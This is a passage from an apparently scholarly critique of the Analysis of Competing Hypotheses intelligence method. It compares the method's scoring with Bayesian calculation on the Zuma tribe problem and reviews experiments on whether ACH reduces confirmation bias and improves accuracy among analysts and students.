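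| Sum of the twelve log-likelihoods | −16.719 | −17.889 | −16.837 | −18.007 |
| Total | −21.041 | −20.211 | −18.574 | −19.159 |

Conda's total is nearest zero, so it ranks first. It leads Dengo by 0.585, and 2 to the power of 0.585 is 1.5, which matches the ratio of 46 percent to 31 percent.

These totals convert back to probabilities, which the analyst can add. Mandel and colleagues specified that the Acanda and Conda are hostile and the other two tribes friendly. Adding 8 and 46 percent gives a 54 percent chance that the man is hostile, up from 35 percent before the analyst knew anything about him. Two ACH scores of −7 can't be added in this way to find the chance that he is hostile, which may be what the government most wants to know.

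Comparing the points for each likelihood shows where ACH loses information:

| Likelihood | ACH points | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0 | −0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0 | −0.74 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.40 | −1 | −1.32 |
| 0.25 | −1 | −2.00 |
| 0.10 | −2 | −3.32 |

### Missing base rates and missing support

The ACH total has no term for the base rate. This matters a lot in Zuma, where the twelve observations together slightly favour Acanda over Conda, but Conda outnumber Acanda six to one. Dhami and colleagues, who studied the same task, note that ACH diverges from Bayes' theorem when the base rates are far from equal.

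Adding base rates to the ACH score would not be enough to put Conda ahead, however. An analyst who broke the four-way tie by choosing the largest tribe would pick Dengo. The analyst would also have to use differences among the likelihoods that ACH does not count against a hypothesis.

ACH does register support indirectly. The man's age supports Conda and Dengo, and this affects the score through the minuses given to Acanda and Bango. But ACH doesn't distinguish between evidence that a hypothesis makes fairly likely and evidence that it makes very likely. Apart from the five low likelihoods that every tribe shares, Acanda has five likelihoods of 0.75 and two of 0.50, while Bango has three of 0.75 and four of 0.50. All the evidence together is therefore 2.25 times as likely if the man is Acanda as if he is Bango, yet the two tribes have the same ACH score.

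The version in the UK defence handbook does count support. On the scale assumed earlier, it ranks Conda first by two points, whichever way the analyst rounds likelihoods that fall on a boundary. Conda is the right answer, but the method reaches it partly by luck, because this version leaves out base rates too. It would still rank Conda first if the tribes were equal in size, when the right answer would be Acanda.

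### Coarse ratings and deleted rows

Having only a few possible ratings can hide small differences or exaggerate them. Lowering a probability from 0.50 to 0.40 makes an observation only slightly less likely, but it gives Dengo a full-point penalty on each of two rows and drops it from a tie for first to last. The larger drop from 0.90 to 0.50 adds no penalty.

Dhami and colleagues blame the five-point scale for some of the tied rankings in their experiment, but it did not cause the three-way tie in the calculation above. Acanda, Bango and Conda have the same low likelihoods, so they would stay tied even if exact logarithms replaced the −1s and −2s. The tie breaks only when the analyst also scores the likelihoods of 0.50 and above.

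Deleting rows can lose information too. According to Mandel and colleagues, analysts get virtually no guidance on how to judge which evidence is useful. They quote the US government's guide as saying that evidence consistent with more than one hypothesis can be judged unimportant. Taken literally, that advice would exclude the man's age, because it fits both Conda and Dengo. His age doesn't help distinguish between those two, but it is nine times as likely under either of them as under Acanda or Bango.

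Two kinds of deletion would change the result in Zuma:

- The man's clothing and skin colour each favour Conda over Dengo by a ratio of only 1.5, so an analyst might delete them as too weak to matter. But the other ten observations cancel out between these two tribes, and the two weak ones supply Conda's whole advantage. Without them, even Bayes' theorem puts Dengo first, at 49 percent to Conda's 32.
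- Having a job and lacking high status each get a minus under every tribe, so they may look uninformative. Deleting them puts Conda alone in first place at −3, with the other three at −5. The analyst would then reach the right answer by throwing away evidence against it, since these observations are more likely under Acanda and Bango.

An analyst who entered likelihoods in the cells would not have to guess how diagnostic the evidence is. Pope and Jøsang (2005) point out in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* that diagnosticity can be calculated once the analyst has judged how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis.

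### The trouble with "consistent"

In the calculation so far, "consistent" means that the evidence is likely if the hypothesis is true. In ACH, it can equally mean that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence.

In Zuma, the choice between these two meanings reverses the ranking. Of people under 40, about 58 percent are Dengo, 39 percent Conda, 3 percent Bango and 1 percent Acanda. Suppose the analyst rates every row by such percentages, giving −2 for 10 percent or less, −1 for between 10 and 50 percent, and zero for 50 percent or more. The totals are −24 for Acanda, −14 for Bango, −11 for Conda and −7 for Dengo. Dengo moves from last place to first because the percentages in every row reflect the base rate, so the analyst counts it twelve times.

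Pope and Jøsang repeat an example from two researchers at the MITRE Corporation that shows the same danger in an intelligence problem. Inspectors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. An analyst who thinks of krypton as a sign of nuclear enrichment may conclude that the country probably has an enrichment programme. But oil companies also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so the gas may be common in countries without a programme. To use invented figures, suppose that 10 in 100 countries like this one have a programme, and that inspectors would find krypton in 9 of those 10 and in 45 of the other 90. Finding krypton would then raise the probability of a programme from 10 percent to only 17 percent, or 9 in 54.

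The MITRE researchers took ACH to require a direct judgment of how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. Pope and Jøsang reply that Heuer's wording also allows another reading. They add that an analyst can derive this probability from the base rate and from how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The derivation is correct, but an analyst who follows the ACH steps never has to state the base rate.

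A reader's comment on Hypothes.is (2024), a site for annotating web pages, suggests more charitably that most people may take "inconsistent" to mean that the evidence is much more likely under the other hypotheses than under this one. That is roughly a likelihood ratio well below one, so if most people do read it that way, the missing definition may do little harm.

This reading would stop analysts from putting a minus under every hypothesis, but the score still wouldn't separate the four tribes in Zuma. Suppose the analyst divides each likelihood by its average under the other three tribes, scoring −1 if the ratio is a half or less and −2 if it is a fifth or less. All four tribes then get −5. A better definition would make two analysts' ratings easier to compare, but the scoring rule would still discard information.

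### Evidence that overlaps

The correct answer of 46 percent for Conda depends on the features being independent. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require this assumption, but they consider it reasonable because they found no sign that participants noticed and allowed for connections between the features.

Changing the assumption can change the answer. In every tribe, the proportion of people under 40 happens to equal the proportion who do not practise a religion. If these are the same people, anyone who knows that the man is under 40 also knows whether he is religious, so the second observation adds nothing. Counting the two observations as one makes Bango the most likely tribe at 47 percent, followed by Acanda at 26, Conda at 16 and Dengo at 11.

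An analyst who uses Bayes' theorem and wrongly assumes independence makes the same mistake as one who gives the observations separate rows in ACH. But Bayes' theorem has a place for the correction:

P(E₁ and E₂ given H) = P(E₁ given H) × P(E₂ given both E₁ and H)

If the second observation is certain once the analyst knows the first, the last term is 1 and the repetition has no effect. If the two overlap only partly, the term falls between 1 and the ordinary likelihood. In ACH, the analyst can merge the rows or leave them separate, but no cell records a partial overlap. In an experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as though they were independent.

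### When ACH and Bayes' theorem agree

The matrix score and Bayes' theorem rank the hypotheses in the same order when the base rates are equal, the evidence is independent, and each ACH point changes the likelihood by the same factor. Suppose a neutral or consistent rating always means a likelihood of 0.8, a single minus means 0.4, and a double minus means 0.2. Each point then halves the likelihood, as in the logarithmic score.

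On those assumptions, the ACH scores from the Iraq example convert into probabilities. "No retaliation" scored −3 and the two kinds of attack scored zero, so the evidence is one-eighth as likely under "no retaliation" as under either kind of attack. With equal base rates, the probabilities are about 6, 47 and 47 percent. If "no retaliation" had started at 80 percent and the others at 10 percent each, the same matrix would give each hypothesis a probability of one-third.

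ACH can also pick the right hypothesis when its assumptions are only roughly true, provided the lead is large enough. If each point against a hypothesis roughly halves its odds, a hypothesis that is initially six times less probable than its rival needs a lead of about 2.6 points to overtake it. A six-point lead would hold despite considerable error in the ratings and base rates, but a one-point lead might not.

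### Why Heuer counted only contrary evidence

Heuer left out the pluses for the practical reason that support is easy to find. Earlier in his book, he also gave the logical reason that supporting evidence can't prove a hypothesis true, but a single incompatible fact can prove it false.

His main illustration was an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule by proposing other sequences and asking whether they fitted. Someone who suspected "ascending even numbers" might try 8, 10, 14 and get a yes. But the real rule was any three ascending numbers, so every ascending even sequence would get a yes too. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had found the rule, and none of 51 were when another researcher repeated the experiment.

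Wason's result is good evidence for choosing tests that separate the hypotheses, but weaker evidence for counting only minuses. A yes to 8, 10, 14 is certain under both "ascending even numbers" and "any ascending numbers", so its likelihood ratio is one. A yes to 3, 5, 7 is impossible under the first rule and certain under the second. The participants mistakenly chose uninformative tests, which Bayes' theorem also gives no weight.

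The reasoning closely resembles that of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Heuer's footnotes in these two chapters cite Wason, not Popper. Niemoczynski (2025) reports in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* that Heuer's later co-author Randolph Pherson called ACH the application of Popper's philosophy of science to intelligence analysis.

Mandel and colleagues think this misapplies Popper. His point concerned universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Intelligence analysts usually deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single report seldom rules one out. The report may be mistaken, or the event it describes may be unusual but possible.

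Their example compares two hypotheses rated on five items of evidence. Hypothesis A has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, so it fits four items very well and one very badly. Hypothesis B has ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. B's ACH score is −1 and A's is −2, so B ranks higher even though almost none of the evidence supports it.

Whether that is a mistake depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose ratings from 2 down to −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With equal base rates and independent evidence, A is then two and a half times as probable as B, so ACH's choice of B is wrong. But if the item that counts against A had a likelihood of 0.01 instead of 0.1, B would be four times as probable as A. The two are equally probable when that likelihood is 0.04, so counting only contrary evidence works in this example only if "highly inconsistent" means nearly impossible rather than unlikely.

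Contrary to Popper, ACH can also rank a refuted hypothesis first. Suppose one item of evidence makes hypothesis A impossible, while three weak items each count slightly against B. On the five-point scale, A scores −2 and B scores −3, so A ranks first. In the logarithmic score, an observation that is impossible under a hypothesis counts as minus infinity, and no other evidence can make up for it.

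Niemoczynski adds that, for Popper, a theory that survives a test has only avoided refutation so far and has not become probable. ACH goes further and ranks the least contradicted hypothesis as the most likely. But a hypothesis may have little evidence against it because nobody has looked for any, or because someone has hidden it. This is a fair objection to reading the score as a probability. His claim that ACH may dismiss a hypothesis because expected evidence is missing is less fair to Heuer, who told analysts to ask whether they could realistically expect to see that evidence.

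In Niemoczynski's example of a suspected Indian nuclear test, ACH favours natural seismic activity because two items of evidence count against it and three count against each rival. His alternative method, in which the analyst adds up ratings of how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, favours a concealed test. The example doesn't show which method is better, because he supplied the ratings himself and two of his hypotheses, "no testing" and "natural seismic activity", can both be true. His method also leaves out base rates.

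### What a defender can reply

Heuer conceded much of this. In the earlier chapter he wrote that intelligence evidence usually makes a hypothesis only more or less likely, so analysts can seldom eliminate one entirely. He thought this weakened their conclusions but did not justify going back to looking for supporting evidence. He also meant the count of minuses only as a rough guide, so the criticisms apply most strongly to later versions that turn it into a numerical score. But he suggested entering likelihoods in the cells without explaining how to combine them, so the criticisms still apply to his version when an analyst has no better method.

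The logarithmic score offers a better defence of Heuer's rule, which is to choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. No likelihood can exceed 1, so no log-likelihood can exceed zero, and evidence can never raise a hypothesis's score. When the hypotheses have equal base rates, the most probable one is the one whose score falls least. Heuer's rule then picks the same hypothesis as Bayes' theorem, as long as the analyst also counts small reductions.

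Those small losses are also limited, because an observation with a likelihood of 0.5 or more can at most halve a hypothesis's weight, while a very unlikely observation can halve it ten times. An analyst with little time should therefore look first at the evidence a hypothesis makes improbable. In Zuma, the likelihoods of 0.40 and above separate the best tribe from the worst by a factor of only 2.4, whereas the base rates differ by a factor of nine. Leaving out the base rates can cause more error there than leaving out the pluses, and an analyst could include them and still use the matrix.

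The remaining argument for ignoring the pluses is psychological. If analysts habitually list evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well, ignoring the pluses could improve their judgments, even though it also discards some useful information. Only experiments can show whether analysts have this habit and whether ACH corrects it.

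## Does it reduce confirmation bias?

Some analysts do have the habit that Heuer described. In an experiment that Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner published in 1989, Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs to judge which of three routes an enemy would use to attack. Each pair gave a first answer and then received 45 reports in three batches. Every batch contained three reports favouring each of the two most likely routes and nine neutral ones, so the analysts had little reason to become more confident in either route. They were generally confident anyway, and tended to become more so. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their answer, but they gave it less weight than a supporting one and sometimes dismissed it as enemy deception.

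Testing whether ACH reduces confirmation bias requires a control group of similar people who do the same task without being told to use ACH. The control group must also show some bias on the task, or ACH will have nothing to reduce. Few of the experiments met both conditions.

### Weighing new evidence after forming an opinion

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the first experiment to test directly whether ACH reduces confirmation bias. Folker had earlier tested whether ACH helped intelligence analysts find the right answer, and it did on one problem but not on another. Cheikes and colleagues ran their experiment for the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They published it again in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, so the article by "Lehner and others" reports the same experiment.

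The participants were 24 volunteers from a large research company. Half had worked as intelligence analysts, for a median of nine and a half years. The experimenters randomly assigned 12 to use ACH and 12 to a control group, and ran the experiment by email.

Both groups investigated an explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa in April 1989. The three hypotheses were that the crew had rammed bags of gunpowder into the gun too fast or too far, that friction had produced a spark of static electricity, and that a crew member had hidden an incendiary device among the bags. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, including testimony from experts who contradicted one another. After each round they divided 100 points among the hypotheses to show how likely they thought each one was.

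The ACH group began with a tutorial that emphasised contrary evidence. They then rated each item against every hypothesis as they read it, on a scale from −2 to +2. The control group read the same items without rating them and filled in the matrix only at the end, so the experimenters could compare the two groups' ratings.

Cheikes and colleagues measured bias by checking whether people's opinions after one round predicted their ratings of the evidence in the next. If the people who most favoured friction after round one also rated the round-two evidence as more favourable to friction than others did, the correlation between opinion and rating would be positive. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and 1 would mean a perfect one. Under Bayes' theorem there should be no link, because the strength of evidence does not depend on the prior probability.

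A positive correlation could have a cause other than confirmation bias. An engineer who knew a lot about static electricity might favour friction from the start and also find more support for it in the later evidence. Random assignment should spread such people across both groups, though perhaps not evenly, since each group had only 12 people.

| Correlation between opinion and later ratings | ACH group | Control group |
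|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.28 (12 people) | 0.36 (12 people) |
| With experience as analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Without experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

Both groups showed bias, and the overall difference between them could have been due to chance. Among the experienced analysts, those using ACH had the higher correlation, but that difference could also have been due to chance. ACH made a clear difference only among people without experience.

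The experimenters compared 984 of the participants' ratings with their own earlier judgments of whether each item counted for or against a hypothesis. Only 14 went the opposite way. The bias appeared instead in how strongly participants rated the evidence. They tended to give +2 to an item that supported their favourite hypothesis and +1 or 0 to a comparable item that supported a rival. This is a problem for ACH because a matrix of pluses and minuses mainly records the direction of the evidence, which people were already getting right, and the analyst still has to judge its strength.

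ACH did affect how people treated irrelevant evidence. Participants sometimes gave a plus or minus rating to an item that the experimenters thought had no bearing on the hypothesis. ACH users made this error at least as often as the control group, but 52 percent of their mistaken ratings were positive, compared with 78 percent in the control group. The control group's leaning towards positive ratings was not significantly related to which hypothesis a person favoured, so Cheikes and colleagues did not count it as confirmation bias. But it resembles the mistake in Heuer's fever example, so the ACH group's more balanced errors count modestly in the method's favour.

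### Why the benefit for beginners is doubtful

The result for people without experience is the best evidence in these experiments that ACH reduces confirmation bias, but the control group's correlation of 0.77 comes from five people. Cheikes and colleagues hadn't planned to compare analysts with non-analysts, and they called the presence of 12 analysts "fortuitous". Researchers who divide a small sample after collecting the data will sometimes find a large difference by chance.

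Their significance test gave a probability below 0.001 of finding so large a difference by chance, but the real probability is almost certainly higher. The test treated these 12 people as 108 separate observations, nine for each person, and those nine are not independent. Someone who rates evidence generously in one round will probably do so in the next, and the points a person gives the three hypotheses have to add up to 100.

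The two groups also rated the evidence at different times. The ACH group rated each item after reading it, while the control group rated all 60 after reaching a final opinion. If people adjust their ratings to fit their conclusions, the delay alone could have raised the control group's correlation. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign of this among the experienced analysts, the only group they checked. They chose that group because ACH had made no difference to it and so could not confound the comparison. They did not rule out the effect among the beginners, who produced the only result in ACH's favour.

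Another flaw, which Dhami and colleagues point out, is that some people in the control group already knew ACH and may have used it. That would have hidden part of any benefit.

If the benefit is real, it would matter mostly for new recruits. The experienced analysts in the control group had a correlation of only 0.18, which left little for ACH to improve. Cheikes and colleagues concluded that ACH in its existing form was not a robust way to reduce confirmation bias, but their results justified testing variations of it.

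### Two experiments without a suitable comparison

Convertino and colleagues (2008) tested a collaborative version of ACH. According to Dhami and colleagues, the study used nine groups of three students who worked from different places. The evidence favoured one hypothesis at first and later balanced out. The experimenters then measured how strongly participants still believed that hypothesis and how much weight they gave the evidence for it. All the groups showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs.

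Since every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether the bias would have been worse without it. It does show that people can fill in a matrix together and still hold on to their first idea. The difference between similar and mixed groups fits Heuer's advice to list hypotheses with colleagues from different backgrounds, although groups of three students are very different from an intelligence agency.

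Kretz and colleagues, in reports from 2012 and 2013, studied 27 junior engineers with no experience of analysis. Early evidence supported one hypothesis, and later evidence conflicted with it. Some engineers used ACH, and others used either link analysis, which maps the connections between people, places and events, or a technique for extracting information from documents and weighting it. The experimenters counted how many hypotheses people generated and how often they chose the one that the evidence supported overall. The ACH users did not consistently do better on either measure.

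Dhami and colleagues object that the other two techniques in the experiment are not mainly for testing hypotheses, so they are a poor substitute for a comparison with people working in their own way. Some of the engineers assigned another technique also knew ACH, which further weakens the result. The experiment does not support the claim that ACH is better than other structured techniques, but it cannot show whether ACH is better than using no structured technique.

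### When early evidence counts for too much

Confirmation bias is hard to separate from the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. People can give too much weight to what they learn first (a primacy effect) or last (a recency effect). *Tunnel Vision in Decisions on Guilt* (Maegherman, 2023) describes an experiment in which German judges all read the same trial proceedings. Of those who had first received mainly incriminating information, 82 percent would have convicted the suspect, compared with 53 percent of those whose first information was less damaging.

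Cheikes and colleagues arranged their evidence to test for something similar. The first 30 items contained no evidence against any hypothesis and supported ramming and sabotage more than friction. The next 30 included more evidence against ramming and sabotage than against friction. The experimenters' ratings of this evidence totaled 2 points against friction and 4.75 against each of the others, so friction would have ranked first on an ACH inconsistency score. It would also have ranked first if the supporting evidence were counted.

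On average, neither group ended up rating friction above ramming. The ACH users raised friction from 23 points after the first round to 32 after the last, but they still gave ramming 36. The control group lowered friction from 30 points to 29 and finished with ramming at 43. The ACH users moved further in the expected direction, toward friction, but individual changes ranged from a fall of 42 points to a rise of 40, and with that much variation the difference between the groups was not significant. The expected direction is also open to dispute, because nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. Participants who rated the evidence differently from the experimenters may have had good reasons to keep ramming in first place.

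Whitesmith's *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) measured order effects and confirmation bias separately. She ran the experiment in 2016 and first published it in 2019. The experiment tested the version of ACH that the Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, an office within the UK Cabinet Office, was then teaching to British analysts.

Participants analysed a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons that American officials had used to support the invasion of Iraq. Whitesmith assumed that everyone began with no preference between the two hypotheses. She found no significant difference between people who used ACH and those who did not, either in how many showed order effects or confirmation bias or in how far confirmation bias influenced their analysis.

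Karvetski and Mandel's summary, that ACH did not mitigate either bias, is a little stronger than the evidence allows. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had a 78 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, but only a 45 percent chance for a difference of 0.5 and 23 percent for one of 0.3. Those figures match a one-sided comparison between two groups of about 19 people. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a small benefit, though its result is evidence against a large one.

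It may also depend on the version of ACH. Participants judged how credible each item was, but the Cabinet Office's method gave no guidance on how to do this and left credibility out of the final score. The possibility of deception or dishonesty influenced those judgments more than anything else. Yet an analyst who suspected that a source was lying could not reflect this in the total, even though Heuer devised ACH for cases of deception. Versions that weight the evidence by credibility might do better, though this experiment gives no particular reason to expect it.

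Whitesmith also combined the results of earlier experiments. The abstracts, which appear under *serial position effects* in ScienceGate, an online index of research, report no compelling evidence that either bias works differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. If the biases do work the same way, experiments on students and jurors are more relevant to analysts than they might seem. Whitesmith proposes that both biases come from the same tendency to settle on one main hypothesis early. ACH ought to help, because the analyst lists several hypotheses before weighing the evidence. But a person can list three hypotheses and still favour one, as the participants in the Iowa experiment did.

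### Choosing which questions to ask

In the tests described so far, participants could not choose which evidence to read. Investigators often can, and they may hold on to a mistaken belief by never asking the question that would challenge it. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020) tested this with 191 law students in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. One group learned about ACH and the other received general information about biases. Both read about a criminal case with a main suspect and chose 6 questions to ask from a list of 24. Half the questions on the list concerned incriminating information and half information that could clear the suspect.

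The experimenters expected the ACH group to ask more of the questions that could clear the suspect, but both groups preferred those questions and rated the exonerating evidence as more important to their decision. After seeing the answers, both groups thought the suspect less likely to be guilty, and their estimates of the likelihood of guilt did not differ.

This experiment had several times as many participants as the others, so it had a better chance of detecting a benefit. But the control group showed no bias towards guilt, so ACH had none to remove. The information about biases may also have helped the control group, but we can't tell without a third group that received neither kind of instruction.

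Maegherman and colleagues concluded that the students had not applied ACH properly. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. The experiment arguably tested a short lesson about ACH more than ACH itself. But anyone who wants to introduce the method has a problem if most people who have just learned it don't use its central tool.

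The preference for exonerating questions is also hard to interpret, because a student who thought the suspect guilty would be testing that belief by choosing one, while a student who thought the suspect innocent would be seeking confirmation. In an experiment that Maegherman describes, Rassin found that law students had no general preference for incriminating investigations, but that their choices followed their first opinion about guilt. A group average can hide this bias, because the choices of people who lean towards guilt and people who lean towards innocence cancel each other out.

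Other legal experiments suggest which part of ACH might help. O'Brien gave participants a mock case file and asked some of them to name a prime suspect partway through, which made them more biased. Asking them to think of reasons why their suspect might be innocent countered the effect, but asking them to think of other possible suspects did not. Rassin later found less bias among people who used a pen-and-paper tool to assess the case than among people who only read an alternative account of the crime. On this evidence, listing alternatives, as in the first step of ACH, probably achieves little unless people then look for reasons why the hypothesis they favour might be wrong.

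### Counting only the support

Heuer worried most about analysts who choose a hypothesis because a lot of evidence supports it. Two more recent experiments looked for this fault by giving people a finished table and asking which of two hypotheses, A or B, was more likely. The table already showed whether each of 12 items was consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The experimenters chose the marks so that different ways of counting would lead to different answers. These invented figures show how that works:

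| | First task: A | First task: B | Second task: A | Second task: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items for the hypothesis | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Items against it | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Someone who counts only the supporting evidence will choose A in the first task and B in the second. Someone who counts only the contrary evidence, as ACH recommends, will choose B in the first and A in the second. Someone who subtracts the contrary evidence from the supporting evidence will choose B both times.

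The first experiment compared three ways of presenting the information to 161 staff and students at a British university. One group saw a table in the usual ACH layout, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. A second group saw the same table with the rows and columns swapped. The third read a paragraph about each hypothesis. Everyone did a task like the first one above, where choosing A suggests that the person counted only the supporting evidence.

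In the ACH layout, 62 percent chose A, about the same as the 67 percent who did so after reading the text. With the hypotheses down the side, only 39 percent did. The experimenters suggest that people find it easier to read horizontally and to deal with one hypothesis at a time, but they did not test this explanation. They found no sign that the layout affected whether people took account of the credibility of the evidence. In a pair of tasks, a change to the credibility labels should have moved people from A to B, and about three-quarters of those in each group who first chose A did switch. The test could not classify people who chose B from the start, who made up 35 percent of the group that read text and 18 and 15 percent of the groups that saw tables.

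This experiment tested the table's layout, so it cannot show whether ACH as a whole works. Participants had no training in the method. They did not think of the hypotheses, gather the evidence, rate it or remove the uninformative items, and nobody told them to prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Anyone who followed that rule would have chosen B in all three groups. The experiment does show that the ACH table doesn't lead people to the rule by itself, so any benefit would have to come from the instructions or from filling in the cells.

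The result is also consistent with Heuer's advice to work across the rows, which was about rating the evidence. Participants in this experiment received the ratings already filled in and only had to judge the hypotheses, which in Heuer's layout means reading down the columns. An analyst could use his layout for the ratings and then swap the rows and columns to rank the hypotheses. Trying this would take almost no effort, but a single task with two hypotheses is weak evidence for changing how agencies draw their tables.

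The second experiment tested whether analysts show confirmation bias at all. On the first day of a training course, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets did the tasks without instruction in ACH, though all of them saw the ACH layout. Their answers suggested that 66 percent weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 percent counted only the supporting evidence and 15 percent counted only the contrary evidence.

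The people who weighed both sides were also the most sensitive to credibility. Excluding one participant who chose B from the start, 98 percent of those who weighed both sides switched to B when the labels changed, compared with 73 percent of those who counted only support and 33 percent of those who counted only contrary evidence. The last figure is unfavorable to ACH, which tells analysts to count this way, but it represents three people out of nine. The experimenters also did not assign participants a way of counting, so people who pay close attention may be more likely both to weigh the two sides and to notice the labels. If so, teaching someone to count differently would not make them more attentive.

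The results of the two experiments depended heavily on who took part. With the same layout and task, 62 percent of the university group chose the answer that suggests counting only supporting evidence, compared with 19 percent of the Dutch group. The Dutch group also scored much higher on a three-question test of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind, averaging 2.3 correct answers to the university group's 0.5. Testing students can therefore make a fault look common when it is fairly rare among analysts. In the Iowa experiment, too, control participants with experience showed much less bias than those without.

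These results don't prove that analysts are free of confirmation bias. About a fifth of the Dutch group counted only the supporting evidence. The evidence in the tables was also already sorted into consistent and inconsistent, so participants had no opportunity to misread it.

### Different habits under one name

Someone could look biased in one of these experiments and unbiased in another without changing how they think:

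| Experiment | What counted as a sign of confirmation bias |
|---|---|
| Cheikes and colleagues | Rating new evidence as more favourable to a hypothesis the person already preferred |
| Convertino and colleagues | Continuing to believe the first hypothesis and giving more importance to the evidence for it |
| Kretz and colleagues | Thinking of few hypotheses, or choosing one that the evidence as a whole did not support |
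| Maegherman and colleagues | Preferring questions and evidence that could incriminate the suspect |
| Experiments with finished tables | Choosing the hypothesis with more support, whatever the evidence against it |

An analyst who thinks Iraq will retaliate might give every report against that view a −1 where a neutral colleague would give it a −2. This analyst would look biased in the Iowa experiment, but might weigh both sides well when given a finished table, because someone else has already chosen the scores. ACH could improve how the analyst adds up the scores while leaving the scores themselves as biased as before.

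Participants given the finished tables had no reason to favour A or B before they started. Those who counted only the supporting evidence were using a poor method of counting, and would have used it for any hypothesis. Heuer's scoring rule targets this fault, which is different from being attached to a belief. That attachment may form only after some commitment. Maegherman describes an experiment in which prosecutors tended to look for confirmation of a suspect's guilt after they had decided to press charges, but not before.

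The experimenters also summarised their results in different ways. Whitesmith counted how many people showed a bias, while Cheikes and colleagues estimated how strong it was across a group. If ACH made everyone slightly less biased, the average could fall while the number of biased people stayed the same. Dhami and colleagues measured five behaviours separately in UK analysts and found mixed evidence that ACH reduced them. An average of these results would therefore not measure the method's effect on any one behaviour.

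Heuer's example of India's nuclear test involved another failure, a missing hypothesis. Cheikes and colleagues gave their participants three hypotheses, and Whitesmith and the experimenters who used finished tables gave theirs two, so participants did not have to think of any themselves. Kretz and colleagues counted the hypotheses that people came up with, and the engineers who used ACH did not consistently come up with more.

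## A randomized trial with fifty UK analysts

A method can make analysts less biased without making them more accurate, so accuracy has to be tested separately. Mandel and colleagues (2018) and Dhami and colleagues (2019) published results from such a test. Both articles describe the same experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, so treating them as two studies would count the same evidence twice.

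Dhami and colleagues examined the analysts' written working to see what each person had done, and Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities and ratings the same analysts gave afterwards.

### How the experiment worked

The participants were taking a course at a UK intelligence organisation, and their trainers asked them to take part. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. The standard deviation for length of experience was more than twice the average, which suggests that most had worked for less than 14 months and a few for far longer.

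Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 25 analysts to learn ACH and 25 to a control group. The organisation's trainers taught the first group in a half-day session with exercises. The control group had its ACH lesson after the experiment. The researchers could not add more participants, because the organisation changed its training.

Everyone worked alone, with pen and paper, on the problem of the captured man from Zuma, who has a 46 percent chance of being a Conda, the most likely answer. The trained group had a response sheet with instructions for all eight steps of ACH. The control group had two blank pages and could use any method, but the experimenters told them to consider the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic information and explain why they rejected the alternatives. These instructions repeat most of step 7 on the ACH sheet almost word for word. The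 trial therefore compared ACH with a short reminder to do some of what ACH recommends, which may have made the groups more alike than trained and untrained analysts would be in an agency.

The final page was the same for both groups. On it, the analysts gave the probability that the man belonged to each tribe, then the probabilities that he was friendly and that he was hostile. They also rated how useful each of the 12 clues had been.

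### What the trained analysts did

Some of the percentages in Dhami and colleagues' article do not match the counts, which are clearer. For example, the article lists 2 of 16 as 4.9 percent instead of 12.5 percent. The totals vary because the experimenters could not always tell what an untrained analyst had done.

| What the analyst did | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all four tribes as hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
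| Listed all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only contrary evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Counted only supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Counted both | 19 of 25 | 16 of 20 |
| Rated the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached the conclusion that their own working implied | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
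| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

The trained analysts were more thorough. More of them listed every clue, and more considered which clues distinguished the tribes. Many more also did sensitivity testing, but that difference is less impressive because the experimenters told only the trained group to do it, and 10 of the 25 trained analysts still did not.

All the trained analysts drew a matrix, but so did 16 of the untrained analysts, so the matrix did not set the groups apart. Fourteen of those 16 put the hypotheses across the top, as in ACH. Apparently, many people draw such a table without training when a problem has four possible answers and 12 clues.

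Most of the trained analysts did not follow Heuer's scoring rule. Only 5 ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, although they had the instructions in front of them. Another 19 also counted supporting evidence, as most untrained analysts did. Dhami and colleagues think counting both kinds of evidence was the better strategy because it uses more of the information. They also mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

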